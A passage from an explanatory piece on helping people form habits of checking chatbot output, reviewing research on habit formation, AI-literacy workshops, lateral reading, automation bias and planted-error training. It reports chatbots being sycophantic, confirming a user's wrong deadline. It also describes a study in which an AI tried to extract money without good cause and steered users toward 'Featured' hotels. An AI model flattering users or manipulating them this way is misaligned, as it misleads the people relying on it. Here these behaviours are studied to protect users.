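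After that, the volunteer has to repeat the action in the same setting, ideally on the same computer and for the same kind of task. People who acted in a stable context had stronger habits in the studies that Singh and colleagues reviewed. If the community centre adopts software that puts the chatbot's text straight into the leaflet, the volunteer will no longer copy anything, so she will need a new cue for the check. But the old association may survive in her memory. Gardner and colleagues give the example of drivers who quickly went back to their cars after temporary road closures ended.

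### How long it takes

Lally and colleagues followed 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students, who each chose a healthy behaviour to perform once a day for 84 days. Typical choices were eating a piece of fruit with lunch and running for 15 minutes before dinner. The researchers asked them to rate statements about the behaviour each day, such as "I do automatically" and "I do without thinking", and used the ratings to calculate an automaticity score between 0 and 42. They expected the score to rise quickly at first and then level off.

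Of the 82 people who supplied enough data, 39 had scores that fitted such a curve well. Their median time to reach 95% of their personal maximum was 66 days, ranging from 18 to 254. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longer times are projections from the fitted curves. The people whose scores fitted poorly had typically performed the behaviour less often, so the median describes those who did comparatively well.

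A simplified version of the curve shows what 66 days means in practice:

A(t) = a × (1 − e^(−bt))

In the equation A(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), A(t) is automaticity after t days, a is the maximum the person will reach, and b sets how quickly they approach it. Suppose a hypothetical person learning to check AI output reaches 95% of their maximum on day 66. Then e^(−66b) = 0.05, so b = ln(20)/66, or about 0.045. They would reach half of their maximum when e^(−bt) = 0.5, which gives t = ln(2)/0.045, or about 15 days. They would be at about 61% by day 21 and 74% by day 30, with growth slowing as they approach the maximum.

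People differ mainly in b. Someone who needed 18 days to reach 95% would be halfway after about 4 days, and someone who needed 254 days after about 59. Lally and colleagues found a median rate of change of 0.042 per day, close to the value in the example. Their equation also allowed for people who started above zero.

Singh and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and advise people to expect a habit to take two to five months to form, rather than the popular figure of 21 days, which they trace to Maxwell Maltz's book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. But only four of the studies measured how long habits took. Two of these, including Lally and colleagues' study, reported medians of 59 and 66 days. A third found that a daily stretching habit took an average of 106 days when people stretched in the morning and 154 days when they stretched in the evening. Individual times across the studies ranged from 4 to 335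 days. In the study with the median of 59 days, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. The reviewers rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

None of these studies involved AI, and most of the behaviours were simple, such as drinking water, flossing or taking a vitamin. They give a rough idea of how long it might take to start opening a website without deciding to, but not of how long it takes to become good at judging what is on it. The participants in Lally and colleagues' study also acted only once a day. An office worker who copies text from a chatbot ten times a day might form the habit of checking in fewer days, but she also has more chances to get into the habit of skipping the check.

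Missing one occasion does little to weaken a habit. Lally and colleagues examined 140 cases in which someone had performed the behaviour on three successive occasions and then missed one. The automaticity score fell by an average of 0.29 points the next day and soon started to rise again. Longer gaps may be worse, since an earlier study of exercise found that people who missed a week were less likely to keep exercising. A class that practises checking during term should therefore expect the habit to weaken somewhat over the holidays.

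### An automatic start and a deliberate check

A habit of opening the election website would help little if the volunteer then looked at the page without thinking. Gardner and colleagues distinguish between starting a behaviour by habit (habitual instigation) and carrying it out by habit (habitual execution). Someone may step into the shower every morning without deciding to and then wash attentively, or may decide to shower and then wash automatically while thinking about work. Because the two can occur separately, even a complicated activity can start automatically.

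Research on exercise supports concentrating on the start. In an experiment, Alison Phillips and Benjamin Gardner measured people's habits of starting exercise and of carrying it out. According to *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior*, only the habit of starting predicted how much people exercised. The review found no other experiment on exercise that had compared the two. Some health programmes already use the distinction. For example, *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, the plan for a trial with people who have had a cancer diagnosis, includes advice to form habits of starting physical activity.

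However, an automatic start does not make the rest easy. Saunders and More (2024, *Some habits are more work than others*) asked 238 adults in the United Kingdom about four health behaviours each, some simple and some complex. Participants reported how automatically they decided to do each one and which of 19 deliberate strategies they had used to keep it up, such as removing distractions or talking themselves into it. For simple behaviours, people used fewer strategies when the start was habitual. Even with a habitual start, they used more strategies for more complex behaviours, and for the most complex ones the habit made no difference to how many they used.

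These are self-reports about health, but checking an AI's work often has the same structure. A quick look at one date is a simple behaviour, whereas reconciling a year's invoices with a folder of files takes time and many steps. A manager who starts the longer check by habit can still give up after ten minutes, so he may need to set aside an hour, close his email or agree to report the result to a colleague.

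The habit is likely to matter most when the person is tired or distracted. According to Gardner and colleagues, habits predict behaviour better when people have little self-control to spare, and deliberate intentions predict it better when they have plenty. But the old habit of pasting has the same advantage, so a tired person will tend to paste until the new habit is stronger.

Gardner and colleagues also think that people who firmly want to stop a habit will usually manage to do so over time. An employee who thinks checking is a waste of time may keep it up through a busy week but eventually abandon it. The training therefore has to give people both a cue to check and a reason for checking that they accept.

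### When most checks find nothing

The biggest obstacle to this kind of habit is that most checks, like those of the chatbots' voting answers, find nothing wrong and so seem pointless. Skipping a check saves time immediately, while any harm may come much later and to someone else.

Rewards may help habits form. In the early theory on which Lally and colleagues based their curve, repetition strengthened a habit only if a reward followed the action. Lally and colleagues did not reward their volunteers for performing the behaviour, and many still developed automaticity. But the volunteers had chosen behaviours they wanted to adopt, so the researchers assumed that doing them was rewarding in itself. They describe the role of rewards as unclear. An employee whose manager has told her to verify every date may not find checking rewarding in the same way.

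Flossing is perhaps a closer comparison, because its main benefit is preventing disease. It showed the largest gain in habit strength in Singh and colleagues' review, at 1.11 standard deviations. However, the reviewers count flossing among the behaviours with immediate rewards, and confirming that a date is correct is less pleasant than having a clean mouth. Microwaving dishcloths to prevent food poisoning, which two of the reviewed studies tried to teach, resembles checking more closely, because people cannot see the germs or know which meal would have made someone ill. The review gives no separate estimate of how well that habit formed.

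One way to build the habit is to reward the check itself, whatever it finds. A teacher can give marks for a record of what a student compared with which source, including comparisons that turned up no error. A manager can thank an employee for confirming a figure as readily as for correcting one. Rewarding only the errors people find would leave most checks unrewarded and tempt people to object to correct text. If people are rewarded just for ticking a box, they may learn to tick it without looking.

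Each check can also produce something useful. If the volunteer prints the address of the official page beside the deadline, the check improves the leaflet even when the date was right. A researcher who opens each article that a chatbot cites can save it. No study has shown that such by-products strengthen a checking habit, but they would reward the person immediately.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that money and feedback can quickly increase checking. But participants answered only seven questions in one session, so the result does not show whether people would keep rejecting wrong answers after the payments stopped. Outside a laboratory, giving feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. A trainer can make sure of this by planting known errors in the material, which also ensures that some checks find an error.

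## Teaching people what to look for

A habit can prompt the volunteer to visit the election website, but she still has to know which parts of the leaflet to doubt and what evidence would settle the doubt. Courses in AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly, try to teach this, but their content varies widely. Some teach people to question the chatbot itself, while others cover tasks that models often fail at, ways to verify a claim elsewhere, or how companies train their models.

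*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the amended article, organisations that supply or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias. This duty takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Neither article prescribes a syllabus. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the focus on suppliers does too little about design and context as causes of the bias.

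### Questioning the chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils in a French middle school. The workshop began with an explanation of how chatbots produce text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluency is no reason to trust an answer. The class discussed common faults in AI answers, then split into small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt (the instruction a user types), predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

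Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it, mostly aged 13 to 15, solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The problems were on paper so nobody could paste them into the chat window, and each came with a suggested prompt. The researchers did not tell the pupils that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Workshop pupils accepted the incomplete prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also wrote slightly better final answers, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

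Some of this could be general suspicion rather than discernment. Workshop pupils also accepted fewer of the complete prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), although that difference may be due to chance. To separate the two, the researchers calculated d′, which measures how well someone tells good prompts from bad ones (zero means not at all). The workshop pupils averaged 0.53 and the others 0.28, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have done more to make pupils act on the problems they noticed than to help them notice problems.

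Two other results are more encouraging. Workshop pupils' opinions about whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as they should. When pupils in the comparison group replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils' scores didn't drop in this way, so they seem to have learned something about which information a prompt must keep.

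The study has several weaknesses. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The results also leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 whom the researchers excluded for not finishing all six problems. If the missing pupils were weaker or less interested, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The researchers did not test the pupils later, or without the chatbot.

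Neither the workshop nor the test covered verifying facts against outside sources, which is the biggest gap for teaching people to check AI output. A pupil could complete the prompt, ask a sensible follow-up question and still believe a false answer. Puppart and Aru came closer to testing this in an earlier study of short AI-literacy teaching, which Clerc and colleagues cite, and found no reduction in over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

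### Where a particular model fails

A trainer could instead tell people which tasks to keep away from the chatbot or check with special care. This works only if the errors cluster in a few areas, because no one could remember hundreds of small topics.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Take a set of test questions with known answers. Let W be the questions the model got wrong, C the ones it got right, and G the ones that fit some pattern, such as "converts between currencies". Then:

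coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 200 questions about travel expenses, and it gets 50 wrong. Thirty of the questions involve converting currencies, and the chatbot gets 12 of those wrong and 18 right. The coverage is 12/50, or 24%, and the error ratio is 12/18, or about 0.67. A broader pattern, "needs more than one step", fits 120 questions, of which the chatbot gets 36 wrong and 84 right. Its coverage is 72%, but its error ratio is only about 0.43. The chatbot fails on 30% of these questions, hardly worse than its overall rate of 25%, so a warning about them would help employees little. A warning about currencies is more useful because the chatbot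 fails on 40% of those questions and employees can recognise them at a glance.

Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They note that a lower threshold may make sense where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

They then applied this threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one requires. For GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, five skills met the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a later model, only one did, and it accounted for 11.2%. Newer models have replaced both, so neither list is of practical use now, but the comparison shows why this kind of training is difficult. A course written for GPT-3.5 would have contained four warnings that no longer applied to GPT-4o, and almost nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors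 lay outside the one remaining pattern. Grouping the problems differently might have revealed more patterns, but users would also have to be able to recognise them.

To test whether people can use such warnings, Stringham and colleagues recruited 20 participants, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The participants saw 20 exam questions from many subjects and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88). The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

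The average also hides sharp declines in some subjects. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, while it rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics and from 13% to 87% on global facts. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the question. These figures come from few people and few questions per subject, but similar mistakes are easy to imagine at work. For example, an employee who has learned that a chatbot is "weak at calculations" would have to decide whether a question about notice periods counts as a calculation.

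Researchers also disagree about what such teaching should achieve. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people the failure patterns of GPT-3.5 and found no improvement in how many exam questions the person and the AI answered correctly together. Stringham and colleagues think this was partly the wrong measure, because someone may realise that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. Their own measure gives that person credit for the realisation.

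The two measures are useful in different situations. In an exam, knowing that the AI is probably wrong does not help a person who has no other source. At work, the same person could look the answer up or ask a colleague, so knowing this would have some value even if it did not improve her unaided answers. No one in either study had that option, so it is uncertain whether the better predictions would lead to better work.

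Poor warnings may also have been to blame for the earlier study's result. Mozannar and colleagues had used software to group similar questions and describe what each group had in common. When Stringham and colleagues tried that method on patterns they already knew, its descriptions scored at best 3.25 on a five-point scale of how well they matched the patterns. They often got scores close to 4 by simply giving GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asking what the questions had in common. A trainer could therefore draft a new list of warnings for each new model with fairly little work, if she had a good set of questions with known answers and someone to correct the draft.

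The teaching would have to change as models change, though, and people do not drop old patterns easily. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants kept attending to their old targets long after those had become distractors. It may therefore be safer to list a model's weaknesses in a reference labeled with its name and a date, and to train habits only for checks that are useful with any model. One such check is to compare a finished report with the list of files it was supposed to cover, which would catch a missing file whether a model or a person had written the report.

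### Looking outside the answer

To decide whether to believe an unfamiliar website, professional fact checkers leave it and search for what others say about the site and its claims, rather than studying it closely. Education researchers call this lateral reading, because the reader moves sideways to other pages instead of down the first one. It suits people who know little about a subject, since they do not have to judge the content by themselves.

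*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, reports a trial of lessons in lateral reading in high school government classes across an urban school district. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups of students to receive the lessons or not, and tested them before and after. According to their summary, students in the classes that received the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of digital content. The Stanford Graduate School of Education describes the trial as the first randomised experiment on this curriculum in an urban district, and quotes Wineburg as saying that "a modest investment of time" can help students avoid many traps.

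The method has also worked in other settings. In Canada, 2,278 middle and high school students completed a curriculum that taught them to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 of them with 287 students in control classes matched by teacher. As the title states, instruction increased students' use of lateral reading as well as their preference for it. *Lateral reading* (2021) extended the approach to an online college course that students took at their own pace, without live lessons.

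These trials measured different things, such as judgements of credibility and the use of particular strategies, so they do not give a single figure for how much lateral reading helps. Improvement at the end of a course also may not last. Brodsky and colleagues gave a delayed test to 994 students who had taken the Canadian lessons. Comparing the results with the same students' earlier ones can show whether they kept using the strategies, but students may also improve for reasons unrelated to the lessons.

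All these lessons were about websites and other online content, not chatbot answers, so applying them to AI requires some argument. Of the three Canadian skills, investigating the source is the hardest to apply, because a chatbot's answer has no author whose reputation or motives a reader could look up. The volunteer could find out how often her chatbot makes mistakes about elections, a rate that varies widely between products. She might switch chatbots because of it, but she couldn't use it to work out which of today's answers is wrong.

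Checking a claim from an AI is much like checking one on a website. The volunteer searches for the registration deadline given in the summary and reads the state's own page. She must not treat another chatbot's answer, or an AI-written summary at the top of the search results, as independent confirmation, because either may repeat the same mistake.

How a reader traces information to its original context depends on what the chatbot provides. If it gives a link, she should open it and find the passage, since a real page may not support the chatbot's claim. If it gives no source, she has to find one. A fact checker investigating a dubious website can often reject the whole site after one search, but a chatbot's answer may contain fifteen claims, fourteen of them correct, so the reader has to choose which to look up. She could start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong,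 such as the deadline, and leave the history of the voting district for later.

Lateral reading starts with a claim, so it can miss omissions. If a report leaves out the March invoices without saying so, the reader has no claim to search for. Searching also helps little when the relevant facts are private, as in a company's accounts or a patient's notes. In those cases, the reader has to compare the output with the original records.

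### How companies train models

Another approach is to teach people how chatbots work, on the assumption that people who understand them are harder to mislead. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial in which a person plays a language model in training. The person first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally tries to pick which of two acceptable responses a scoring system rates higher. Wrong choices worsen a score on the screen. The lessons also explain how models can make up facts and how they use emotional appeals.

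The researchers randomly assigned 274 adults in the United States to take the tutorial or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then chatted with an AI that tried to influence them. One version asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, a second tried to get money without any good cause, and a third recommended hotels and marked some as "Featured". Across the three versions, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group. If half of the video group gave in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The evidence is rather weak (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be close to zero.

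Resisting persuasion also differs from detecting errors. The main result counts refusals to give to a genuine charity together with refusals to give to an AI with no good cause, although refusing the charity is no better a judgement than giving to it. Among people who did pay, those in the tutorial group gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI with no good cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This may reflect discernment, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay. In the hotel task, the tutorial group rated the AI as more ethical than the video group did, although it was steering them towards particular hotels.

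The experiment also cannot show that understanding how training works made the difference, because the tutorial included examples of manipulation, which may have served as a direct warning. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because the history video also mentioned AI's limitations. Fan and colleagues found some evidence that an interactive lesson can make people harder to influence, but they did not test whether it helps anyone notice a wrong date.

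Knowing about one specific weakness might be more useful. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. If the volunteer asks "The deadline is the 21st, isn't it?", a sycophantic chatbot may confirm her mistake, and she may take its answer as a second opinion. The error started with her, so looking for signs of a bad answer might not help.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Each person ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice afterwards. The researchers scored the rankings against those of experts.

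The chatbot's advice repeated some of people's mistakes. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts' rankings did not, and people who included more of these items got advice that contained more of them. The more of a person's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse its advice and the person's final ranking tended to be. People who knew little therefore got less help than people who already knew a lot.

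All participants then watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. A second video gave one group general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking the chatbot to evaluate an idea critically, and asking for evidence.

The special training did not reduce the share of people's errors that the chatbot repeated. It did lower the odds that the chatbot would put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the user had, by about 74% relative to the other group. But neither group's final rankings improved more than the other's. Part of the drop in exact matches may be a statistical accident. Before the training, the specially trained group's wrong items had matched the chatbot's order more closely than the other group's had, and unusually high scores tend to fall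 on a second measurement.

The comparison is also demanding because both groups had already heard about sycophancy in the first video. It tests whether more detailed advice adds anything to a brief warning, so it provides little evidence about the value of the warning itself. Koyuturk and colleagues offer a further explanation for the poor result. A model may reuse whatever is prominent in the conversation even if it has no tendency to please the user, so a polite request for criticism may not stop it from repeating an error already in the conversation. A person who wants a second opinion should therefore ask the question before revealing her own answer, ideally in a new conversation. This advice still needs a direct test, because the researchers have not yet analysed which strategies people adopted and which of those helped.

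### A test on trained doctors

The studies discussed so far involved schoolchildren, students or members of the public. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed patients in written cases. All had completed an AI-literacy course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate AI output critically. The course took 20 hours, ten times as long as the French workshop.

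Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose to consult both ChatGPT (GPT-4o) recommendations and conventional medical references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the chatbot's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot.

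Three physicians then marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

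These averages probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because three of the second group's six cases came with correct advice. If the doctors in the second group did as well as the first group on those three cases, the flawed advice lowered their average score on the other three by about 23 points.

The trial shows that doctors who had taken a substantial course, including lessons on critical evaluation, were still quite vulnerable to bad advice in their own field. They also had advantages over the typical office worker, since they knew the subject, had reference works available and were free not to use the AI. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. It also can't show whether the doctors would have done better without a chatbot, because it had no group working without one.

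The scores do not show at which step the checks failed. Some doctors may have accepted a recommendation without looking anything up, because nothing triggered a check. Others may have compared it with what they knew but reached the wrong verdict, because they found the chatbot's reasoning more convincing than their own. A reminder to check would help only the first group. The second would need to experience the chatbot being persuasive and wrong. An instructor can provide that experience through practice on deliberate errors, but few people get it from a lecture about the limitations of AI.

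## Practising on planted errors with feedback

Everyday work gives people little practice at catching mistakes in persuasive AI output. If an office worker checks ten chatbot outputs a day and 2% contain an error that matters, she meets one such error in a five-day week on average (50 × 0.02 = 1). She learns from it only if she catches it or hears about it later, and many errors cause harm she never sees. If one error in five comes to light, she gets one useful lesson every five weeks.

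A planted error is a known mistake that someone puts into material on purpose, to train or test the people who check it. Suppose a trainer plants an error in one output in ten and reveals it once the worker has given her verdict. The number of lessons she gets each week is then:

L = n × [p + (1 − p) × e × r]

Here n is the number of outputs she checks in a week, p is the share with a planted error, e is the rate of real errors in the rest, and r is the share of real errors that are discovered. Without planting, L = 50 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.2. With one output in ten planted, L = 50 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.2), or about 5.2. She would need nearly five years of ordinary use to get 50 lessons, but only about ten weeks with planting.

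Planting errors also raises the share of outputs that contain an error from 2% to just under 12%. This may matter as much as the extra lessons, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described what researchers now call the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening. The same pattern has appeared in many other experiments. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but only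 40% when one in ten did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

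Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. But a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them there and knew that the laboratory session was an experiment.

People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases, but when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they spotted it in only 27%. Someone who often catches wrong dates in AI output may therefore still overlook an invented quotation if she has seen only one or two before.

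Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to say that a target was there when targets were rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other things. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that researchers were more likely to publish striking results. Haste may also contribute to misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed fewer targets when they could correct their responses, which suggests that they often realise their mistake just after making it. A short delay before an email goes out, with a button to recall it, would give an office worker the same chance.

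All this research is about looking at pictures, which is a different task from reading a chatbot's summary. People checking AI output also usually get little feedback, so they may suffer less from the prevalence effect than people in many experiments did. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people come to expect no target. Without feedback, the effect can shrink or even reverse. In some experiments, people sorting items one at a time began to count borderline cases as members of a category once clear examples became scarce. But a lack of feedback is not a dependable protection, because the radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic, where nobody told them straight away whether they were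 right.

### What planted targets can and cannot do

Researchers have tried many remedies for the prevalence effect, and most have failed. For instance, showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at made no difference. Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they interrupted a long search for rare weapons with a short burst of trials in which half of the images contained a weapon and people were told after each response whether they were right. Afterwards, people missed fewer of the rare weapons, although they had received no feedback on those.

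Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either together in the middle of the session or scattered throughout it. Both arrangements helped people find more of the real Ts without noticeably increasing false reports.

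In a second experiment, 160 people looked for the letters T and O. When every planted target was the same letter, people became better at finding only that letter. When the planted targets were a mixture, people improved at finding each letter roughly in proportion to how often it had been planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the planted trials, which may explain these results.

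A fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. Across both groups, people found the frequently planted letter 78.9% of the times it appeared, up from 70.5% in a session without planting. The improvement did not clearly depend on feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect more targets. The group with feedback was more accurate overall, but its advantage was not clearly larger in the session where it received feedback, so its members may have been better searchers to begin with. The researchers still recommend feedback because people cannot learn from a planted target they don't notice.

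Feedback probably matters more for people checking AI output than it did for these students, who already knew what a T looks like. A worker who accepts a summary that misrepresents its source may not know what she missed until someone shows her.

Airports have planted fake threats in screeners' real work for years. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that the threat was fake. The system records each screener's results, and screeners who score below a set standard in a month must take more training.

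Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. However, the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily find out which settings work best because the performance data are classified. According to its subtitle, the breast-screening study mentioned earlier found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having each scan screened twice. An organisation with enough staff could therefore compare planting errors with asking a second person to check the most important outputs.

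### Practising with a machine that fails

Psychologists in Berlin have studied how people learn to check automated advisers. Their participants, mostly engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Before accepting it, participants could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which they had to click to see. This is similar to checking a chatbot's claim against a source, because the evidence is available but takes effort to open.

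In a 2008 experiment from this series, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

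*Misuse of automation*, a larger follow-up by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, gives a clearer idea of the benefit. The researchers trained 88 students for several hours to find faults by themselves, then introduced the aid and warned them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then diagnosed either five or twenty faults correctly before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. The other half saw no wrong diagnosis until the one at the end.

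Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, nine (20%) followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had. Everyone had received the same warning, so the difference measures what experiencing a failure added to the warning. Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed for a full check, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take noticeably longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then partly recovered, but they kept checking.

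These results are promising, but they come from only 11 people who made the mistake, and the two failures were at most about two hours apart. The experiment does not show whether one bad experience would still protect someone a month later. It does show that more checking has limits, since five of the 11 had opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

Practice with one kind of failure may not help with another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, half of the participants practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the other half practised with one that worked perfectly. Both groups were told that the aid could fail. When it first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the people who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. At the second miss, the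 figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned-only group had learned nearly as much from one miss during the test as the other group had from training.

Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the 23 participants followed it, and practice with silent failures made no difference. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of a machine separately, so training should include failures of every main function. The same may be true of chatbots. A manager who has practised on invoices with wrong totals may be no better prepared for a report that leaves out March. To practise on omissions, he needs incomplete reports and the folder of files to check them against.

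### Whether a warning would be enough

Planting errors takes work, so an employer may prefer to tell people that the AI makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the result. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared these two messages. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some read general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision.

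The warning about errors led people to check more, but the message about responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and better judges of applicants may simply have been more thorough. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, but self-ratings are poor evidence that the decisions improved.

The result for responsibility surprised the researchers, because in an earlier flight-simulation experiment people had made fewer such errors when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. One possible reason is that a sentence in the instructions has less effect than knowing someone will ask about the decision afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues' findings give employers some reason to include a specific warning about errors, which costs almost nothing. The Berlin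 experiments suggest that adding an actual failure to the warning works better than the warning alone.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on automated systems, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still followed wrong advice after experiencing a failure.

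### The fake phishing emails

The most discouraging evidence comes from fake phishing emails, a kind of planted error that employers send to their staff. The emails imitate messages from criminals trying to steal passwords, and anyone who clicks on the link sees a short lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) tested such lessons on about 19,500 hospital staff with ten fake campaigns over eight months. The training made almost no difference to how often people clicked.

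Phishing resembles AI use in that the bad items are rare, look like the good ones, and reach people who are busy with something else. The hospital staff were also doing their ordinary jobs, whereas the students in the Berlin laboratory had been paid to concentrate on a simulator. A method that works in a laboratory could fail in an office for the same reasons that the phishing lessons failed in the hospital.

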